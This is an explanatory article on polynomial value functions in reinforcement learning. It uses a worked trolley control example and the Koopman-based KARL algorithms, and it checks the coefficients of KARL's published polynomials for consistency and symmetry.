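# Readable value functions in reinforcement learning: what the coefficients of a learned polynomial reveal

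## What is a value function, and how can one be written as a formula?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls something, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which takes the agent's current situation and returns one number, the total reward or penalty to expect from then on. In most modern systems a neural network computes that number, and people can't interpret the network's parameters individually. A value function can also be a short polynomial with a learned coefficient for each term. A person can print the polynomial, ask why one coefficient is much larger than the rest, and change it.

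### One small task

A trolley sits on a rail, x metres from a mark. Once a second, a controller shifts it by u metres, so its next position is x + u. Each second, the controller receives a penalty of x² for the trolley being away from the mark, plus u² for moving it.

The position x is called the state, u is the action, and x² + u² is the cost of one step. A designer who uses rewards instead of costs would write −(x² + u²). The rule x′ = x + u, which gives the next state x′, is called the dynamics. A policy is the rule the controller uses to pick u in each state, such as "do nothing" or "go halfway to the mark".

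The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, so later costs count less. Here γ is 2/3, which is lower than practitioners normally choose but gives round numbers.

The state-value function V of a policy is the expected discounted total of costs from a given state onwards if the controller follows that policy. Suppose the trolley starts at x = 4 and the policy is to move halfway to x = 0 at each step. The positions are 4, 2, 1, …, the step costs are 20, 5, 1.25, …, and the discounted total is 20 + 3.33 + 0.56 + … = 24. The same calculation works from any starting point, so each policy has its own formula for V.

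| Policy | Action | V(x) | V(4) | Cost of the first step from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | u = 0 | 3x² | 48 | 16 |
| Jump to the mark | u = −x | 2x² | 32 | 32 |
| Go halfway | u = −x/2 | 1.5x² | 24 | 20 |

Doing nothing earns the highest reward on the first step but the lowest total reward afterward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in its list of practical pitfalls, and the table shows why the two differ.

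No policy does better than going halfway in this task, so 1.5x² is also the optimal value function. The trolley task has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The optimal controller for such problems is called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), and the optimal value function is always a quadratic polynomial.

The action-value function Q(x, u) is the total cost if the controller takes action u in state x, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards. For the optimal policy, Q(x, u) = x² + u² + (x + u)². From x = 4, the total cost is 32 if the controller first waits one second (u = 0), 24 if it moves by −2, and 32 if it jumps all the way to 0 (u = −4).

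### The Bellman equation

Adding up an endless series of costs is awkward, and the Bellman equation avoids it. A state's value must equal the cost of the present step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the optimal value function the equation reads

V(x) = minimum over u of [ c(x, u) + γ E V(x′) ],

where c(x, u) is the step cost and E stands for the average over possible next states when the dynamics are partly random. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, stresses what this buys: a quantity whose definition involves infinitely many rewards turns out to satisfy a condition that involves only one step.

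We can check this with the trolley example. If V(x) = 1.5x² and γ = 2/3, the discounted next value is (x + u)², so the expression in brackets becomes x² + u² + (x + u)². Its minimum is at u = −x/2, where it equals 1.5x², which is V(x).

A wrong candidate fails the check. For V(x) = 2x², the right-hand side is about 1.57x², so the gap between the two sides, called the Bellman error, is about 0.43x². Substituting 1.57x² into the right-hand side gives 1.51x², and repeating the step gives 1.502x², so the coefficient approaches 1.5.

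The equation also gives a way to choose actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a one-step lookahead, in which the controller works out where each action would lead from the current state and takes the one with the best total. This needs a model of the dynamics, because V scores states and the controller has to predict which state each action produces. Q needs no such model because it already accounts for the action's consequences, but it is a function of more variables.

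### A weighted sum of named terms

The trolley's value function came out as a formula because the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. For harder problems someone has to choose the form of the answer in advance and let data settle the numbers. The form that matters here is

V(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x),

where x now stands for the whole state, however many variables it has. The functions φ₁ to φ_m make up the dictionary, which a person fixes before learning starts. The weights w₁ to w_m are the coefficients, and learning consists of finding them. The form is old. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), a paper on planning in large decision problems, traces it to work by Bellman and co-authors in 1963.

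A value function of this form is usually called linear because it is linear in its coefficients, even when it is nonlinear in the state. For example, 1.5x² is a parabola in x, but doubling the coefficient 1.5 doubles every value. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Neural Networks in Linear Discrete Action Spaces* (2019) makes the same point about polynomial value functions, whose features can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Linearity in the coefficients makes them comparatively easy to fit, using methods close to ordinary regression.

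A common dictionary consists of monomials, products of powers of the state variables. The order of a monomial is the sum of its powers, so x²y has order 3. For a state with three variables x, y and z, there are ten monomials of order 2 or less:

1, x, y, z, x², xy, xz, y², yz, z².

Product terms represent how the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the pole's lean angle and rotation speed are both positive to the right. Fast rotation to the right is bad if the pole already leans right and good if it leans left. A sum of separate terms in angle and speed cannot represent this, but the product of the two is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so one coefficient on the product can.

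For n variables and order up to d, the number of monomials is the binomial coefficient C(n + d, d). This is the number of ways to distribute d identical tokens among the n variables and a discard pile. The number of tokens a variable receives is its power, and discarded tokens account for monomials of order below d. Three variables give C(5, 2) = 10 monomials at order 2 and C(7, 4) = 35 at order 4. Some textbooks instead cap the power of each variable separately, which allows terms such as x²y²z² and gives 27 monomials for three variables at "order 2".

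The best-documented modern example is Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning (KARL), a family of algorithms that fit such a formula using a linear model of how the dictionary terms change from one step to the next. The first version of *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* (Rozwood, Mehrez and colleagues, March 2024) used monomials up to order 2 by default and also tried orders from 1 to 4. With three state variables, the number of terms ranges from 4 at order 1 to 35 at order 4.

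The formula can only express effects that the terms in the dictionary cover. In theory, a suitable polynomial can approximate the true value function as closely as one likes, as *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Neural Networks in Linear Discrete Action Spaces* notes, but a polynomial picked at random will probably do badly, and any higher-order effect has to be added by hand.

### Costs, rewards and the meaning of a plus sign

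Reinforcement learning traditionally maximizes rewards, while control engineering minimizes costs. The two fields share most of their mathematics. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) lists value functions and Bellman recursions as part of their common foundation. Converting a value function from one convention to the other flips the sign of every coefficient and replaces the maximum with a minimum, but the resulting policy stays the same.

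A value function that counts costs is called a cost-to-go. Lower values are better, and a large positive coefficient means that its term can add a lot to the cost. The trolley's 1.5x² is a cost-to-go, and it would be −1.5x² if expressed in rewards.

The first version of KARL contains both conventions. Rozwood and colleagues define V as an expected sum of negative costs, which would make higher values better. But the error that their value-iteration algorithm minimises uses costs without the minus sign and a minimum over policies, and the resulting policy gives more probability to actions with lower totals. The polynomial they print for a fluid-flow task must therefore be a cost-to-go, and anyone who relies on the definition alone will read every coefficient backwards. The coefficient of +267.93 on x² means that states with x far from zero have a high cost-to-go, which fits the task, where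 the step cost grows with the squared distance from the origin.

When a value function measures cost, a positive coefficient on a term that is never negative, such as x² or z², can only add cost. But a positive coefficient on x adds cost where x is positive and reduces it where x is negative. A positive coefficient on xy adds cost where x and y have the same sign and reduces it where their signs differ.

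### The same job done by a neural network

One of the baselines in KARL's first version is a form of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard neural algorithm, with a value network that has one hidden layer of 256 units. For a state with three variables such a network computes

V(x, y, z) = b + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, pⱼx + qⱼy + rⱼz + sⱼ),

with j running from 1 to 256. There are 768 weights on the inputs, 256 constants sⱼ, 256 output weights aⱼ and the final constant b, which makes 1,281 parameters against the polynomial's ten.

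This is also a formula and could be printed, but its length is only part of what makes it hard to interpret. Doubling any hidden unit's p, q, r and s and halving its a leaves the network's output unchanged for every state. Infinitely many sets of parameters therefore give the same function, and a reader learns nothing about the task from seeing that one particular a equals 0.8. Swapping two units also changes nothing, so "the weight of unit 17" can refer to different things in two copies of the same function. And a unit contributes only where the expression inside its bracket is positive, so the effect of its output weight depends on four other numbers. The constant b is the only parameter a reader can describe on its own, since it shifts all values equally.

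If two polynomials agree throughout some region of the state space, however small, they have the same coefficients. The coefficient on y² is therefore a property of the function itself, at least where the data cover a full region and not just a curve through it.

The two designs are related. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* points out that a linear value function has the same expressive power as a single-layer network that takes the dictionary functions as its features. A person chose and named the polynomial's features, whereas a network with a hidden layer learns its own. This makes the network more flexible, but its output weights apply to features that nobody has named.

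### Value, policy and dynamics

Someone who asks for an explanation of an agent may want to know how good a situation is, what the agent will do in it, or how the world will respond. For the trolley, these are three separate formulas, with V(x) = 1.5x² for the value of the situation, u = −x/2 for the agent's action, and x′ = x + u for the world's response.

The other two can't be worked out from the first. If an electrician wires the trolley's motor backwards, so that x′ = x − u, the optimal value function is still exactly 1.5x² by symmetry, but the right action is now u = +x/2. Someone with only the value formula could tell that being farther from the mark is worse, but not which way the controller should push.

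A badly wrong value function can also produce a nearly optimal policy. Suppose the controller does its one-step lookahead with 3x², the value function of doing nothing, which is twice the correct value everywhere. It will choose u = −2x/3, and its true long-run cost will be 1.56x², only 4% above the best possible. Adding a constant to V changes no actions, because it raises the total for every action by the same amount. A coefficient's effect on the values is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

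Research on explaining reinforcement learning agents mostly tries to explain their behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Saulières has no separate category for explaining value functions, and treats readable models of the environment as one way to understand the policy. Formulas are rare even for policies. Saulières finds 54 works whose policy can be understood from its form, and four of them write it as an equation.

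KARL's two algorithms differ in how directly the readable value function determines the agent's actions. Soft Koopman Value Iteration (SKVI) computes its policy from this function and a fitted model of the dynamics, so the polynomial is used directly in every choice of action. In Soft Actor Koopman-Critic (SAKC), the state-value function is an equally readable polynomial, but a neural network chooses the actions, so reading every coefficient does not reveal the rule the agent follows.

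## How are the coefficients learned from data?

KARL learns its coefficients in two stages. The first stage uses data from an agent acting at random to fit a model of how each dictionary term changes from one step to the next. The second uses that model to work out the value function. SKVI and SAKC differ only in the second stage.

A variation on the trolley is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the rail dips at the mark, so that each second the trolley rolls halfway back on its own and the controller then shifts it by u metres:

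x′ = 0.5x + u.

The step cost is still x² + u², and the dictionary is 1, x and x². The discount factor γ is now 0.99, as in the revised version of KARL.

### The Koopman operator

Most models of dynamics take a state and return the next state. The Koopman operator, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931, takes a function of the state and returns another function of the state. For any function g, the new function gives the expected value of g one step later:

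(𝒦g)(x) = E[ g(x′) ].

If the controller does nothing, the trolley moves from x to 0.5x, so the operator turns x into 0.5x and x² into 0.25x². The operator is linear, meaning that it turns a weighted sum of functions into the same weighted sum of their results, so it turns 3x² + 2x into 0.75x² + x. It is linear even when the dynamics are nonlinear. Under x′ = x³, for instance, it turns x into x³, x² into x⁶, and 3x² + 2x into 3x⁶ + 2x³.

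The Bellman equation contains the expected value of V at the next state, which is 𝒦V, so for a fixed policy the equation is V = c + γ𝒦V. If V is a weighted sum of dictionary terms, a program needs only the effect of 𝒦 on each term to solve for the weights. For the do-nothing policy, substituting V = wx² gives w = 1 + 0.99 × 0.25w, so w is 1.329. This takes one linear equation, with no simulation or repeated updating. Finding the best policy takes more work because the equation then includes a minimum over actions, which is not a linear operation.

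### One matrix for every action

Once the controller can act, the next value of each term depends on u, so there is a separate operator for each action. On the trolley's dictionary it is a 3 × 3 matrix, K^u, whose rows come from expanding 0.5x + u and its square:

| Expected next value of | Weight on 1 | Weight on x | Weight on x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | u | 0.5 | 0 |
| x² | u² | u | 0.25 |

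If φ(x) is the column of dictionary terms, K^u φ(x) gives their expected values at the next step. If w is the column of coefficients, wᵀK^u φ(x) is the value function's expected value at the next step.

KARL has to estimate this matrix without knowing the dynamics. Rozwood and colleagues give the action a dictionary of its own, ψ(u), which for the trolley could be 1, u and u². They then form every product of an action term with a state term, which mathematicians write as ψ(u) ⊗ φ(x). Here there are nine products: 1, x, x², u, ux, ux², u², u²x and u²x². Each recorded step supplies a state, an action and the state that followed, and least squares finds the matrix M that best predicts the next dictionary terms from these products:

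minimise over M: Σᵢ ‖ M (ψ(uᵢ) ⊗ φ(xᵢ)) − φ(xᵢ′) ‖².

This is ordinary linear regression, run once for each dictionary term. Given enough varied data for the trolley, the regression sets 21 of M's 27 entries to zero and recovers the other six exactly (the 1 in the table's first row, the two entries for x and the three for x²). When the dynamics are partly random, least squares estimates an average outcome, as the operator's definition requires.

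The Koopman tensor is the same set of numbers stacked as three 3 × 3 matrices, one for each action term. To get the matrix for a particular action, the program multiplies each of the three by its action term and adds the results: K^u = K₀ + uK₁ + u²K₂. A single regression thus covers all actions. Rozwood and colleagues note in a 2023 workshop version of the paper that this includes actions that never occurred in the data. With three state variables and order 2 throughout, the tensor has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 entries. Separate matrices for 101 actions would have 10,100 entries, and each matrix would have to be learned from its own share of the data.

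The products matter because an action's effect often depends on the state. The row for x² contains the product ux, since a push to the right raises x² if the trolley is on the right and lowers it if the trolley is on the left. Models that only add a term for the action to a linear prediction cannot represent this. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015) give an example of this problem in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*. Three dictionary terms described a small nonlinear system perfectly until the control acted on the variable whose square was in the dictionary. The rate of change of the square then included a product of state and action, so the linear description no longer held. That product is one of the regressors in KARL's tensor.

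### Soft Koopman Value Iteration

SKVI starts with a set of coefficients w, which are often poor. It derives a policy from them, uses that policy to compute better coefficients, and repeats.

The word "soft" refers to a term α ln π(u|x) that KARL adds to the step cost, where π(u|x) is the probability of choosing action u in state x. The term makes it costly to put all the probability on one action, so the agent keeps exploring. The constant α sets how strongly. For given coefficients the best policy then has an explicit formula, a softmax:

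π(u|x) = exp( −[ c(x, u) + γ wᵀK^u φ(x) ] / α ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The square bracket holds the cost of the present step plus the discounted cost-to-go from the next state, and actions with lower totals get higher probabilities. As α shrinks towards zero, the policy settles on the single cheapest action.

The factor γ belongs in this equation. The revised version omits it, although its Bellman equation includes γ and the value is 0.99 in its settings. The workshop version also omits γ in the main text but includes it in the same expression in an appendix.

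One pass of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of states from the recorded data.
2. For each state, compute the square bracket above for every action on a grid.
3. Combine these totals into one target per state, −α ln Σᵤ exp(−[…]/α), which is a smoothed version of their minimum.
4. Regress the targets on the dictionary terms. The regression coefficients are the new w.

The program repeats the pass until the average squared Bellman error is small or stops improving. Step 2 covers actions that nobody took in the recorded state, so SKVI needs both the tensor and either a formula for the cost or a fitted model of it.

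For the trolley we can first ignore the smoothing and take the true minimum. If the current value function is px², the bracket is x² + u² + 0.99p(0.5x + u)², and its minimum over u is again a multiple of x². The new coefficient is

1 + 0.2475p / (1 + 0.99p).

Starting from p = 0, the passes give 1, then 1.1244, 1.1317 and 1.1321, after which the first four decimals stop changing. Setting the new coefficient equal to the old one gives the quadratic 0.99p² − 0.2375p − 1 = 0, whose positive root is about 1.132. The controller's best action is u = −0.264x. Because each target is an exact multiple of x², the regression in step 4 fits it exactly, and the coefficients of 1 and x stay at zero.

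With the smoothing restored at α = 1 (the revised version's setting for SKVI) and a grid of 101 actions from −5 to 5, the coefficient on x² stays practically the same, provided the best actions lie well inside the grid. The policy becomes a bell curve around −0.264x with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The constant falls from 0 to about −250, because each step earns a bonus for randomness that lowers the target by about 2.5, and discounting at 0.99 multiplies a steady per-step amount by 100. A cost-to-go from SKVI can therefore have a large negative constant even though no step cost is negative. A finer grid lowers the constant further because the policy can spread over more actions. These shifts in the constant don't affect the agent's choices.

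Omitting γ would also mainly affect the constant. The coefficient on x² would converge to 1.133 instead of 1.132, a difference too small to notice, but each pass would lower the constant by another 2.5, so it would never converge.

A value function can have a small Bellman error and still be far from correct. If we add 100 to the trolley's correct value function in every state, the Bellman error is only 1, because the mistake appears on both sides of the equation and 99% of it cancels. Bellman error measures whether the values of successive states are consistent with each other, and consistent values can all be wrong. Rozwood and colleagues also warn, in the first version of their paper, that with finite data a suboptimal value function can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

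Their experiments also leave some doubt about whether the passes converge on harder problems. In the first version, changing the batch from 8,192 to 24,576 states made almost no difference to SKVI's results, as expected for a regression with so few coefficients. But on two of the four test systems, results were best at 150 training epochs and worse with fewer or more. If the coefficients had converged by 150 epochs, further passes would have changed nothing. The first version lists an analysis of convergence as future work. In the revised version, they claim stronger convergence guarantees for KARL than for earlier Koopman-based controllers.

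### When the dictionary is not closed

The trolley's regression was exact because its dictionary is closed under the dynamics, meaning that for any fixed action, the next value of each term is a weighted sum of terms in the dictionary. Such a dictionary spans a Koopman-invariant subspace, which *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) defines as a set of functions that the Koopman operator maps into itself.

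A small change to the dynamics destroys this. Let

x′ = 0.5x + 0.1x² + u.

The term x is still fine, since its next value uses only x, x² and the action. But the next value of x² is now

0.25x² + ux + u² + 0.2ux² + 0.1x³ + 0.01x⁴,

and the dictionary has no x³ or x⁴. Adding them doesn't help, because the next value of x⁴ contains x⁸. Under these dynamics the operator doubles the order of every polynomial, so no finite list of monomials is closed apart from the constant alone.

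The regression still returns a matrix, but it replaces the missing terms with the combination of 1, x and x² that fits them best on the data. This approximation, called a projection, depends on where the data lie. If the recorded positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best approximation of x³ is 0.6x, and the row for x² gains a weight of 0.06 on x. If they are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the approximation is 5.4x and the weight is 0.54, nine times as large, even though the physics is the same. SKVI uses the matrix entries to compute its targets, so the coefficients of the value function also depend on where the data lie.

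Some nonlinear systems do have closed dictionaries. Brunton and colleagues discuss one in which x goes to λx and y goes to μy + (λ² − μ)x², with λ and μ fixed numbers. The terms x, y and x² are closed, since x² goes to λ²x². But KARL also needs the value function to be a weighted sum of the same terms. With a step cost of x² + y², the value function includes y², whose next value contains x²y and x⁴. The four terms x², y², x²y and x⁴ are closed and can express the exact value function. The standard list of monomials up to order 2 has only x² and y², while the list up to order 4 has all four.

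The rolling trolley shows the opposite failure. The dictionary 1, x is closed under x′ = 0.5x + u, and its tensor is exact. But the dictionary can't express 1.132x², so the best value function KARL could learn from it would be a straight line.

Brunton and colleagues derived their dictionaries from the equations of motion, and they consider it quite rare for a system to have a closed dictionary that includes the state variables. Someone who has only data must usually settle for an approximation.

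### Soft Actor Koopman-Critic

SAKC modifies a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) that has four neural networks: a state-value function V, two action-value functions Q₁ and Q₂, and the actor, which outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over actions. SAKC replaces the V network with wᵀφ(x) and keeps the other three. For three state variables and one action, those three networks have roughly 4,600 parameters in total with the layer sizes in KARL's first version, whereas an order-2 polynomial has ten coefficients.

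The parts learn from one another while the agent interacts with the system.

- The polynomial V moves towards the average of Q − α ln π over the actor's own actions.
- Each Q network moves towards r(x, u) + γ w̄ᵀK^u φ(x), where r is the reward and w̄ is a slowly updated copy of w that keeps the target from shifting too fast.
- The actor moves towards the softmax of Q.

Ordinary SAC computes the target for Q from the value of the next state that actually occurred. SAKC uses the Koopman tensor's prediction instead, so any error in the fitted tensor affects the Q networks as well as the readable part. SAKC also learns the coefficients through many small gradient steps, whereas SKVI solves for them directly in each pass.

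The polynomial affects behaviour only through this chain, so if training stops before the parts are consistent with each other, the polynomial and the actor can imply different preferences.

The two algorithms also have opposite sign conventions, because SAKC's equations are written in terms of rewards, with r = −c. If the software follows these equations, a positive coefficient on x² in a SAKC polynomial means that large x is good, whereas in SKVI it means that large x is bad.

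### The four test systems

Rozwood and colleagues test both algorithms on four simulated systems. In the table, dx/dt is the rate of change of x, u is the action, and v₁ and v₂ are random disturbances drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper numbers its variables from zero, but they appear here as x, y and z.

| System | Dynamics | Target state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | x′ = Ax + Bu, with fixed matrices A and B | Origin |
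| Fluid flow | dx/dt = 0.1x − y − 0.1xz; dy/dt = x + 0.1y − 0.1yz + u; dz/dt = −z + x² + y² | Origin |
| Lorenz 1963 | dx/dt = 10(y − x) + u; dy/dt = (28 − z)x − y; dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z | About (8.49, 8.49, 27) |
| Stochastic double well | dx/dt = 4x − 4x³ + u + 0.7v₁ + xv₂; dy/dt = −2y + u + 0.5v₂ | Origin |

The fluid-flow system is a simplified model of fluid passing a cylinder. Its variables x and y are the strengths of the two most energetic patterns in the flow, and z tracks a slower shift in the average flow, so none of the three is a position in space. Without control, the model settles into a steady oscillation in which x and y trace a circle of radius 1 and z stays at 1. The controller has to suppress this oscillation by acting on y.

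The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, where tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. In the double well, a particle tends to roll into one of two low points, at x = 1 and x = −1, and the target is on the hump between them.

The step cost in every system is a quadratic penalty on the distance from the target plus a quadratic penalty on the action. In the first version, the weights are all 1 except in the Lorenz system, so the cost is the squared distance plus u². The Lorenz system weights the action at 0.001 to encourage the controller to act. Because the Lorenz target is not the origin, expanding its cost produces linear terms, such as −17x from (x − 8.49)². Large linear coefficients in a Lorenz value function may therefore reflect only the target's location.

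Only the linear system has a closed dictionary of monomials. Monomials up to order 2 are also enough to represent its value function, as they are for any linear system with a quadratic cost. In the other three systems, the rate of change of a monomial can contain terms of higher order. The rate of change of x² contains x²z in the fluid-flow model, that of xy contains x²z in the Lorenz system, and that of x contains x³ in the double well. The Koopman tensor is therefore an approximation at any finite order for these three systems.

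By default, the tensor comes from 30,000 steps of data, which the first version collects as 100 runs of 300 steps. The agent picks its actions uniformly at random between the smallest and largest actions that an LQR controller takes on the same system. In the first version, the default order is 2 for both state and action terms.

The revised version instead uses a search over 50 runs to set the dictionary orders, from 1 to 4, and the number and length of the data-gathering runs, so the tuned agents don't necessarily use 30,000 steps. SKVI chooses among 101 actions. With both dictionaries at order 4, a system with three state variables and one action has a tensor of 35 × 35 × 5 = 6,125 entries, about twenty times as many as at order 2.

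### Limits on the method

Rozwood and colleagues list the choice of dictionary as their first limitation. In their revised version, they say that Koopman methods are generally not robust to a badly specified dictionary, and that this is a bigger problem for KARL than for earlier controllers built on Koopman models. Those controllers mostly used model predictive control, which replans at every step from fresh measurements and can therefore work with a fairly poor model. KARL builds the model's predictions into the value function, so the model has to be accurate.

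A longer dictionary does not always help. When the first version varied the orders for SAKC, order 2 worked best on the linear and Lorenz systems, higher orders helped on the fluid flow, and the order made little difference on the double well apart from one bad configuration. These results are averages over only five random seeds. The proposed remedy is to start with a large dictionary and use a regression that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero, which would also leave fewer terms to read.

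A program can also learn the dictionary. *Automatic feature identification in least-squares policy iteration using the Koopman operator framework* (Zagabe and Peitz, 2026) trains a Koopman autoencoder, a neural network that learns the features along with their linear dynamics. On test problems that included an inverted pendulum, it needed a reasonable number of features compared with the hand-chosen set of a classical method, and it reached optimal or near-optimal policies about as quickly as that method. But the learned features, like a network's hidden units, have no names, so this approach gives up the main advantage for someone who wants to read the coefficients.

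KARL also fits its tensor offline, from a fixed set of data gathered before the value function is learned. If that set misses part of the state space, the tensor extrapolates there. Random actions make this a risk, because a random agent may spend little time near the target, where a good controller spends most of its time. The first version sketches a recursive method that would update the tensor with each new observation, but leaves testing it to future work.

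The grid of actions limits only SKVI. Someone has to choose its range and spacing, and its size grows quickly with the number of controls. With 101 settings for each of two controls, there are already 10,201 combinations to evaluate in every state. With continuous actions, the sum in the target becomes an integral that generally has no simple formula. In the workshop version, Rozwood and colleagues tried keeping the coefficients from the discrete method and training a neural network to imitate the softmax policy over continuous actions. The agent then doesn't have to choose from the grid, but its policy is no longer computed directly from the readable formula.

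## What do the published polynomials say, and can a reader check them?

The two papers on KARL print five value functions. The first version has one, for the fluid-flow system, and the revised version has one for each of the four test systems. All five are costs-to-go, so lower values are better. SKVI learned the first version's polynomial with monomials up to order 2:

V(x, y, z) = −333.80 + 22.59x − 8.01y − 157.57z + 267.93x² − 80.52xy − 27.16xz + 173.22y² + 6.29yz + 149.42z².

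At the target, the origin, this gives −333.80. At x = 1, with y and z still zero, it gives −43.28, so the estimated long-run cost is about 291 higher one unit away along x.

The revised version's fluid-flow polynomial goes up to order 4. The checks on that version's four polynomials use these terms and values:

| System | Terms and values |
|---|---|
| Linear system | Coefficients of 1.19, 1.01 and 1.07 on the three squared terms; linear terms close to zero |
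| Fluid flow | 46.61xy², 29.87xz² and −11.82x³z; a value of about −260 at the target and −513 at (4, 0, 8) |
| Lorenz 1963 | At the target, a slope of about (−257, −410, 189) in x, y and z, and a curvature in z of about −9.9 |
| Stochastic double well | 3.20y |

A reader can check the published polynomials against the tasks' equations and cost functions, which are public. These imply certain facts about the true value function, such as where it is lowest and which terms it can't contain. Nobody has an exact value function for the three nonlinear systems, so their polynomials can't be compared with one directly. The checks below are arithmetic on the printed coefficients. Where they need KARL's settings, they use the revised version's discount factor γ of 0.99, entropy weight α of 1 and grid of 101 actions.

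### The linear system

This system is the easiest to check because its dictionary is closed and its true value function is quadratic. If the revised version kept the earlier versions' cost weights of 1, a state one unit from the target along one axis incurs a cost of 1 on the first step. Later costs can't be negative, so the coefficient on each squared term must be at least 1.

The general form of this argument appears in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), which covers linear systems whose agents get a bonus for random actions, as KARL's do. For a policy that on average chooses u = −Kx, the value function is a quadratic plus a constant, and the matrix P of the quadratic satisfies

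P = Q + KᵀRK + γFᵀPF.

Q and R contain the cost weights on the state and the action, and F = A − BK moves the state forward one step under the policy. The diagonal entries of P are the coefficients of the squared terms. The last two parts of the sum can only increase those entries, so each must be at least 1, the matching entry of Q.

The printed coefficients of 1.19, 1.01 and 1.07 all pass. The linear terms are close to zero. They should be exactly zero, because reversing the signs of the whole state and the action changes neither the dynamics nor the cost.

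This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because SKVI adds the known step cost to its targets in every pass. The 1 in 1.19 comes from the cost function that the designer wrote, and only the remaining 0.19 depends on what the program learned about the dynamics. A single variable that shrinks to 40% of its value at each step without control would have a coefficient of 1.19, and one that shrinks to 10% would have 1.01. A Koopman tensor with the wrong decay rates would give different coefficients, but they would still be above 1.

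A reader can run a stricter test by solving for P directly. This gives the exact coefficient for every squared and product term, while the test above gives only a lower limit for three of them. Rozwood and colleagues' code includes the linear system, an LQR controller and the tuned SKVI settings for each environment. In the workshop version, they obtained their LQR controller for this system from a standard library function, dlqr, which solves the problem without discounting. To include the discount, the reader has to multiply A and B by √γ before calling dlqr.

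### What the constant term means

As with the rolling trolley, the −333.80 at the target comes from the entropy term, not from anything the controller earns by being there.

For a system without noise whose target is the origin, we can work out the constant exactly. Write V(x) as V₀ + W(x), with W zero at the target. Putting this into SKVI's update at the target gives

V₀ = γV₀ − α ln Z₀, so V₀ = −α ln Z₀ / (1 − γ).

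Here Z₀ is the sum of exp(−[c(0, u) + γW(x′)]/α) over all actions u on the grid. An action that has zero cost and leaves the state at the target adds 1 to the sum, and a high-cost action adds almost nothing, so Z₀ is a soft count of the actions with near-zero cost at the target.

Doubling the number of actions in the same range roughly doubles Z₀. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, this lowers the constant by 100 × ln 2, or about 69, although the task is the same. The rolling trolley's constant is about −250, of which about −230 comes from the spacing of 0.1 between actions and only about −20 from the width of the policy.

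The revised fluid-flow polynomial has a constant of about −260, which corresponds to a Z₀ of about 13. If the action penalty u² accounts for most of the differences between actions at the target, this Z₀ implies a spacing of about 0.13 between actions, and therefore a grid about 13 units wide. A reader can check this width against the action range in the code.

The entropy term has little effect on the rest of the formula when the problem is close to linear-quadratic. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) derives this for a method that approximates a control problem with quadratics around a planned trajectory. The ordinary and entropy-regularised value functions differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the state, so they have the same slopes and curvatures. Each step contributes to that amount, and in KARL's discounted setting, summing the contributions produces the division by 1 − γ.

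The constant has to be read differently in two of the four systems. In the double well, random disturbances keep pushing the particle off the target, and the resulting cost raises the constant. In the Lorenz system, the target is at about (8.49, 8.49, 27), so the constant is the estimated cost-to-go at the origin, where the step cost is 873.

By the same reasoning, no state in any of the four tasks can have a true value below −461.5 with the revised version's settings. Step costs are never negative, and the entropy term can lower the cost of a step by at most ln 101, or about 4.6. The discounted sum of that reduction over all future steps is 461.5.

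### Mirror images

If we reverse the signs of x, y and the action u throughout a run of the fluid-flow system and leave z alone, we get another possible run. The first two equations change sign on both sides, and the third stays the same because x and y appear in it only as x² and y². The cost x² + y² + z² + u² also stays the same. Every run from (x, y, z) therefore has a mirror image from (−x, −y, z) with the same cost, so the two states must have equal values.

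This rules out any term in which the powers of x and y add up to an odd number. An order-4 dictionary in three variables has 35 terms, and 16 of them should have coefficients of zero. The revised polynomial includes 46.61xy², 29.87xz² and −11.82x³z, which are all among those 16. The xy² term alone makes the polynomial's value 93 higher at (1, 1, z) than at the mirror image (−1, −1, z), although other odd terms may offset part of the difference.

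The symmetry requires four of the ten terms in the first version's polynomial to be zero: 22.59x, −8.01y, −27.16xz and 6.29yz. Their coefficients are smaller than most of those the symmetry allows, and the largest is about a tenth of the coefficient on x². The four terms also nearly cancel on the cycle that the system settles into without control, where x² + y² = 1 and z = 1. There they add up to −4.57x − 1.72y, which never exceeds 5 in size, while the whole polynomial varies by about 130. So the polynomial is nearly symmetric on the cycle, even though these four coefficients are wrong.

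The argument relies on two assumptions, one about the task and one about the data. The task is symmetric only if the action range is, meaning that every allowed push has an equal push in the opposite direction. The LQR actions that set the range in the first version may not be equally large in both directions. In the workshop version, Rozwood and colleagues describe the ranges as "mostly random". A lopsided range would give the true value function some odd terms, though probably small ones if the best actions lie well inside the range.

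The assumption about the data is that the agent visited mirrored states equally often. This matters because the fluid-flow dictionary isn't closed, so the regression's substitutes for missing terms depend on where the data lie. It wouldn't matter with a closed dictionary that could express the value function. A fit to positions between −1 and 1 replaces x³ with 0.6x, which is odd like x³. A fit to positions between 0 and 2 replaces it with 3x² − 2.4x + 0.4, which loses most of the symmetry.

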